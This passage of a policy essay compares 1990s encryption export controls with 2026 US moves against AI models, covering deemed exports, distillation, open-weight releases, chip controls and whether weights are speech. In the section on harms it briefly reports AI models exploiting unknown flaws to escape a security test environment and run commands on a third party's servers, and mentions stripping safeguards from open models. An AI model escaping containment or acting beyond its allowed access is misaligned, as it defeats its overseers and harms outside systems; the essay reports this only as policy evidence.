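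Both grounds also required an export. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a prompt and gets back an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only if it amounts to a "release". BIS said in 2016 that potential access was not a release. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control when no technology or source code was transferred.

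The government's best reply is that access to Fable might gradually transfer the technology itself through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A rival that collects enough of Fable's answers can use them to give its own model some of Fable's abilities. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes work back from object code to source code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is less helpful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can be an ordinary export, although Anthropic was not sending them any code.

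The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer from a model could also be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. The June letter did not rely on this argument and named the models rather than their answers. Rozenshtein also suggests that the published exclusion might have protected Anthropic because the software was widely disseminated. This is less convincing, since Anthropic had given many people access to its models but had not released the files to the public.

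On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued in the federal court in Washington to cancel the order and block its enforcement. The company employs developers in Canada and used Fable to build its product. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, it argued that no export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also argued that the order interfered with "informational materials", which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects from some presidential controls.

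A week later the government lifted the controls, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. That may have made the case moot, leaving the court nothing to decide, although judges sometimes continue with a case when the government could easily do the same thing again. No ruling on the order's legality appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

### Kimi K3 and the open letter

Congress had been considering restrictions on Chinese models since early 2025. That January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Nine days later Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced S. 321, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would have banned importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, with prison terms of up to 20 years. An American could plausibly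 have broken the import ban by downloading DeepSeek's weights, and might have broken the export ban by posting weights where people in China could get them. The Trump administration was friendlier to open models, and its AI Action Plan that July called for encouraging American developers to release them.

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Within a day, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), it had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking of how well models build the visible parts of websites and apps. No Chinese model had led that ranking before. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, noted that Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

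The White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and the Treasury warned of sanctions. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that K3 had compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. Some officials suggested retaliating with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Export controls were poorly suited to this because American companies were importing the Chinese weights. Blocking those imports would take something closer to the import controls that Freeh had reportedly wanted for foreign encryption.

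American technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, organised it. *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), lists the other signatories as Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM, Hugging Face and more than 20 other companies. OpenAI signed a few days later.

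The letter opposed a ban on open weights and compared open models to the open-source software that runs much of the internet. It asked policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation, and to address misappropriation through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". CEPA reads this as rejecting the charge that Moonshot had used stolen material. The quoted wording is more cautious. It distinguishes distillation, a common technique, from theft but does not establish which one Moonshot used.

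Many of the signatories had money at stake. NVIDIA and Dell sell hardware to people who want to run models themselves, and earlier that year Microsoft and NVIDIA had announced software and a chip for running fairly large models on laptops. These signatories were no more neutral than the computer makers whose sales forecasts Burns had cited in support of Pro-CODE, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

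Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the company had never advocated such a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He added that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He was more worried about authoritarian governments building the most powerful models, which they might never release.

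Amodei wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He argued that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence could take years. His proposal could stop the release of an open model that failed the tests, but it would not ban open weights as a category.

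The White House's framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities before release was more limited. It was voluntary and covered only closed models, Tech Brew reported. Tech Brew suggested that officials saw little point in reviewing open models because anyone could download them and remove the safeguards. But because those safeguards shouldn't be relied on, it is more important to test a model's abilities before release.

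### China's draft controls and the bills in Congress

China was meanwhile reconsidering whether to release its best models openly. President Xi Jinping praised open source in a speech the day after K3's release, but China's Commerce Ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. On 16 October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covered the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but excluded access through an application programming interface (API), the usual way for other companies' software to use a hosted model.

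China thus proposed no limits on the kind of access that the United States had restricted in June. Later that month, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, interpreted the draft as a sign that China might be moving away from its long support for open models.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to items covered by the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending in Congress at the end of June. Mayer Brown sees the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power it had claimed over Fable. The bill would not apply to weights that people download and run on their own computers.

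The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley introduced in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would affect open models more directly. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them, whether or not their weights are open. Neither this bill nor Hawley's earlier bill on China has become law. Both will lapse, as Pro-CODE and SAFE did, unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

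## How far the encryption case carries over to open-weight AI

### Who draws the comparison

After the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 and threatened Chinese ones in July, critics compared these moves to the encryption controls of the 1990s. Most cited the people affected by the old controls and did not mention the bills in Congress. *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a blog post by the security company Corgea, recalled the investigation of Philip Zimmermann over PGP and the activists who printed an encryption algorithm on T-shirts that legally counted as weapons. LMG Security (2026), another security company, also cited the investigations. The technologist Anuradha Weeraman (2026), in *Because We Can*, recalled buying a similar T-shirt from the makers of OpenBSD, a free operating system. The EFF cited its own lawsuits against the controls.

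Zimmermann released PGP in June 1991. Federal investigators opened their case in 1993, far too late to keep the program in the country, and dropped it in early 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether he had exported anything. His case shows that copies of a file can spread faster than investigators can act, but it is weak evidence about files that are harder to produce or more dangerous to share.

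SAFE appears in Blue Owl Group's *From PGP To ChatGPT*, an undated essay apparently from early 2024. The essay recounts the House Commerce Committee's 1997 fight over the Oxley-Manton amendment, which concerned police access to encrypted data. Representative Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that criminals would avoid any product with such access, that hackers would exploit it and that foreigners would not buy it. Nobody in the current dispute wants to require built-in police access in open-weight models, so this part of SAFE's history is less relevant than its export clauses. Pro-CODE seems to have dropped out of the discussion altogether.

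Many of the 2026 comparisons were also about hosted models, because the June order covered only those. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* contrasts the most advanced models with software that people can download, copy and transfer. Open weights are much closer to PGP because people can do all three with them.

### Copying, foreign supply and computing power

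Nobody can recall weights once they are released, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes, and the same was true of PGP. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) concludes that restricting weights would deny Chinese laboratories little.

Foreign supply is a stronger argument now than it was in the 1990s. American companies dominated packaged software then, while the best open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese. Estimates of how far open models trail hosted ones depend on the date and the measure. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) say in *Unbundling AI Openness* that the lag is often less than six months, but the 2024 report they cite, by the research group Epoch AI, found lags of 5 to 22 months on different benchmarks. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, put the performance gap at about 15%.

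More recent open-weight releases have come closer to the leading models. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed within one percentage point of leading American models in June 2026, at about a fifth of the price. Stout quotes a judgement that Kimi K3, released in July, was "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026, which would put it about half a year behind.

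Even a short lag makes open-weight AI different from encryption. A 128-bit cipher from Finland could be as strong as one from California, and it stayed strong. A model that is six months old may lack the ability that worries officials about the newest one. The foreign-availability argument therefore applies to each new ability only after a delay, so a government could reasonably restrict only the newest models.

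The larger difference is in the resources needed to make the product. Bernstein wrote his encryption program as a student, and Zimmermann needed only a personal computer. The 2025 diffusion rule set its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. A single Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, would take about 8,000 years to perform that many at 40% of its top speed. Developers therefore need thousands of such chips, and governments can track and restrict large shipments of them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

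Stout is sceptical even of chip controls, which he compares to expensive speed bumps. He cites a study of American export rules for China from 2007, which found that the rules reduced imports of the targeted goods at first but also led Chinese companies to spend more on research and file more patents. The White House said that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand to build K3. If so, the controls failed to stop K3, though they may have made it slower or more expensive to build.

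Companies that run models for others give governments a second point of control. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented. A partial ban is probably feasible for the largest models. K3's weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, more than 40 times the memory of a high-end home graphics card, so most people who want to use K3 will rent it from a hosting company, which a government can find and regulate. But smaller models run on laptops, and determined users can rent from a company in another country.

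Developers of hosted models can also slow their rivals by preventing distillation. Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout argues that the company selling access is best placed to stop this, because it sees new accounts, payments and patterns of use long before a regulator does. Preventing distillation would protect American models without restricting published weights, but it would not affect models that foreign laboratories can build unaided.

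Export controls on the published files would work badly. Just Security points out that developers would have to check who was downloading a model, which would end open access, and that Americans could still misuse it within the United States.

### Harm to others and help for defenders

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A kidnapper could use PGP to hide messages from the police, depriving the state of evidence or intelligence, but still had to commit the kidnapping by other means. A capable AI model can carry out part of an attack. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had used flaws unknown to the software's makers to escape an internal security test environment, and had run commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. These were OpenAI's own models, but downloadable models lag only a short time behind them, which suggests that they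 may soon be able to do something similar.

A company hosting a model can close an attacker's account or add a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable. Once someone has the weights, nobody else can do either. Further training can also bypass a model's built-in safeguards, as Özcan and colleagues note. Within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language sites discussed how to remove its safeguards, according to the R Street Institute. Nobel and colleagues describe an earlier case in which criminals built WormGPT from an open model to write malware and phishing emails.

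Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. The industry's July letter, in the copy posted by Microsoft (2026), warned that relying on closed models creates a few "single points of failure", while open ones let many researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription is too expensive a way to protect billions of devices, but a free model running locally might check them for phishing and suspicious activity.

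The R Street Institute also argues that restricting one model does not prevent others from gaining similar abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic limited an earlier Mythos model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Within weeks, two security firms got comparable results by running several older open-weight models together on the same programs. However, the firms already knew that Mythos had found flaws in those programs, which made their search easier.

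The case for giving defenders open models is good in software, where the person who finds a flaw can often fix it and send the repair to everyone. It is weaker in biology because, as Amodei argued, developing a defence can take years. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that hacking with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but that governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. By then, however, they could not recall the weights. The essay describes bioterrorism as scarier, but offers the reassurance that most bioterrorists have been bad at it. That is less reassuring if they failed for lack of expertise, which a capable model might supply.

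These risks do not by themselves justify a ban on open models. Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. SAFE's supporters had less reason to accept such a requirement, because weakening encryption would also have made its lawful users less safe.

### Are model weights speech?

Opponents of AI controls often cite two encryption cases under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts the better-known one. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish the source code or a paper describing it, so he sued.

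A district court ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It expressly left open whether object code was also speech. The court then agreed to rehear the case before more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, which therefore binds no court. It never issued another opinion, because the government relaxed its rules and let Bernstein post his work.

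The second case, *Junger v. Daley*, left a ruling that still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It did not strike down the export controls, but sent the case back for a lower court to consider the newly relaxed rules. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

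In the encryption lawsuits, the courts gave source code some protection but never finally decided whether the encryption controls were constitutional. Two nearly opposite readings of the lawsuits therefore go too far. The EFF says they helped establish that "code is speech", while Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* says the debates that followed them settled that governments can control intangible code.

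Extending First Amendment protection from source code to weights is a further step. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment might limit what it could do about open models. Rozenshtein disagrees. He compares the source code of a toy model, which anyone with basic programming knowledge can follow, with its weights, a list of numbers that even an expert cannot read. People share weights mainly so that computers can run them. He also repeats the law professor Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger*, that a padlock is not speech even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works.

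Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with two other law professors, adds that no human writes the weights either, because an automated process produces them. On this view, a law against releasing dangerous models mainly targets what the weights do rather than what they express.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, makes the best case on the other side. He argues that a language model's weights are data representing a huge body of human writing, and that its developers choose what goes into that body and how much each part counts. The Supreme Court has long protected editors who select and arrange other people's words. Paradis also argues that readability can't be the test, since nobody can read the marks on a CD without a machine. He would give weights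 more protection than the algorithms that run them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude instead that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms but not the weights.

The comparison with a CD is not very convincing, because a CD plays back what somebody recorded, while a model produces sentences nobody wrote. The point about editing is harder to dismiss. A law barring models trained on certain political views would clearly restrict speech, but a law against releasing models that can help someone make a biological weapon would interfere much less with developers' editorial choices.

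Much depends on how closely a court would examine such a law. Paradis favours strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. The Lawfare article predicts that courts will apply intermediate scrutiny at most, which requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a rule that restricts speech no more than necessary. Paradis accepts that national-security laws have sometimes survived strict scrutiny, so neither side thinks the First Amendment rules out all regulation.

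Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that the government should build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to obtain a lasting ban, and prove that the ban is justified. The court must also rule promptly. The *Bernstein* panel objected to the encryption rules partly because they lacked these safeguards.

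The June order against Anthropic would have done badly by this standard. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the order "standardless" and wants Congress to set clear standards and a defined process for any future licensing. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow a licensing system, but warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for a technology that changes this fast.

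### What the old controls achieved

Encryption controls did not stop strong encryption from spreading. Netscape, for example, released its web browser with 40-bit encryption for export and 128-bit encryption for Americans. According to a history published by Packt, the company could not keep the stronger version in the United States because anyone could download it. Weeraman concludes that the controls restricted only American vendors and their overseas customers. But those customers were a large share of all computer users, and many of them used the weak version because it was the one they were offered, which is roughly what the NSA wanted.

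The controls also did damage long after they ended. Export versions of web encryption used 512-bit public keys, which work differently from the 40-bit and 128-bit keys discussed earlier and must be much longer to be equally strong. In 2015, many websites still supported these weak keys so that old browsers could connect. That March, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could alter its opening messages so that the website offered an export-grade key, and a bug made many browsers accept it. The attacker could then break the key with about $100 of rented computing and read the traffic.

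Logjam, disclosed two months later, used a similar trick against another method of agreeing on keys. It exploited a flaw in the web's encryption protocol, so it needed no browser bug. Browser makers and website operators had to remove a weakness that had served no legal purpose for 15 years.

Controls on AI would be less likely to leave this kind of damage. FREAK and Logjam worked because strong products had to remain compatible with weak ones, but a strong model does not become weaker because a restricted one exists. Anthropic can also change or remove a filter on its own servers at any time. The more likely harm is that people who lose access to a good model will leave flaws in their software that the model would have found.

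The delay is more relevant to AI. Stout says that export controls buy time at best, and that their value depends on how the United States uses it. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI. Even if both are right, a delay can be worth having. The NSA benefited from every extra month that foreign messages stayed readable, even if nobody used the time for anything else. But delaying the release of a model that is good at hacking by a few months helps mainly if software makers use the time to fix their products. An American rule provides that time only if foreign developers do not release an equally capable model first.

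### Who needs a new law

Burns and Goodlatte were trying to loosen existing controls on encryption, so as long as Congress did nothing, the FBI and NSA kept the controls they wanted. Published weights are generally uncontrolled, so deadlock in Congress now favours the people who release them. The obstacles that stopped SAFE, such as rival committees and the threat of a filibuster or veto, would now hinder people who want restrictions.

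Some restrictions on open weights might not need Congress. The exclusion of published material from export controls is a Commerce Department regulation, and in December 1996 the department removed encryption software from that exclusion without a new law. It could try the same with weights, but it would face lawsuits over free speech and the limits of its authority. Mark and Scher think that a full licensing system would need new legislation. Other existing powers have gaps. Stout notes that putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies, would not stop Americans from downloading its models. A ban under emergency powers would run into the exemption for informational materials, which courts used to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

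The industry coalition is as broad as the one behind SAFE, but its members' interests differ more. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counted 77 signatories to the July letter soon after its release, including Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell access to hosted models. Anthropic and Amazon had not signed. The total later passed 230, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. In the 1990s most software companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad, and lifting export controls would have helped them all. But free open-weight models compete directly with some of the signatories' products. About a week before the letter appeared, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open weights "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in the most advanced models.

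The side favouring restrictions has changed more. The police organisations that opposed SAFE could tell members of Congress about particular cases in which encryption had blocked an investigation. Supporters of limits on open weights include some officials worried about China and some AI safety researchers, and the two groups disagree about whether the main danger is a foreign rival or the technology itself. They do not yet have a comparable network of local officials lobbying for them.
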